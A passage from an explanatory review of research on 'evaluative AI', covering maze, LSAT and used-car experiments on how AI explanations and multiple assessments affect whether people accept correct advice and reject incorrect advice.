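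The method works best if people can verify the comparison. Fok and Weld predict that, for the maze question about which of three exits is nearest, drawing the shortest path to each exit would produce complementary performance. This seems a little optimistic. If the drawn paths were 40, 52 and 60 squares long, a person could measure them, but she could not tell from the drawing whether a shorter route led to the second exit. She would have to search for one or trust the AI that none existed.

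So far, the case for evaluative AI rests more on argument than on tests. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with systems that "recommend and defend" an answer, and predicts that it will help people trust AI to the right degree. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose building it on computational argumentation, a formal way to represent claims and the arguments that support or attack them. Several models could then contribute arguments that people could contest. Their position paper sets out a research programme and does not show that people would make better decisions.

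The LSAT experiment offers some indirect support. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of each of the four options, so students could compare the options instead of reading a defence of only one. This may partly explain why the students followed more correct advice and recovered from more wrong advice. But they also saw the AI's recommended answer, and no group saw the same model explain only that answer, so the experiment can't show how much the other three explanations contributed.

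People may also respond to the amount of evidence rather than its strength. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, as well as the overall advice. They accepted more correct advice than people who saw only the overall advice (74.7% compared with 69.8%), but rejected less incorrect advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%).

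The change came from cases where the two assessments agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. In a real system, agreement might justify more trust. But if one model writes all the evidence, several points supporting an answer may repeat the same mistake, and a reader who counts them as independent will be too confident.
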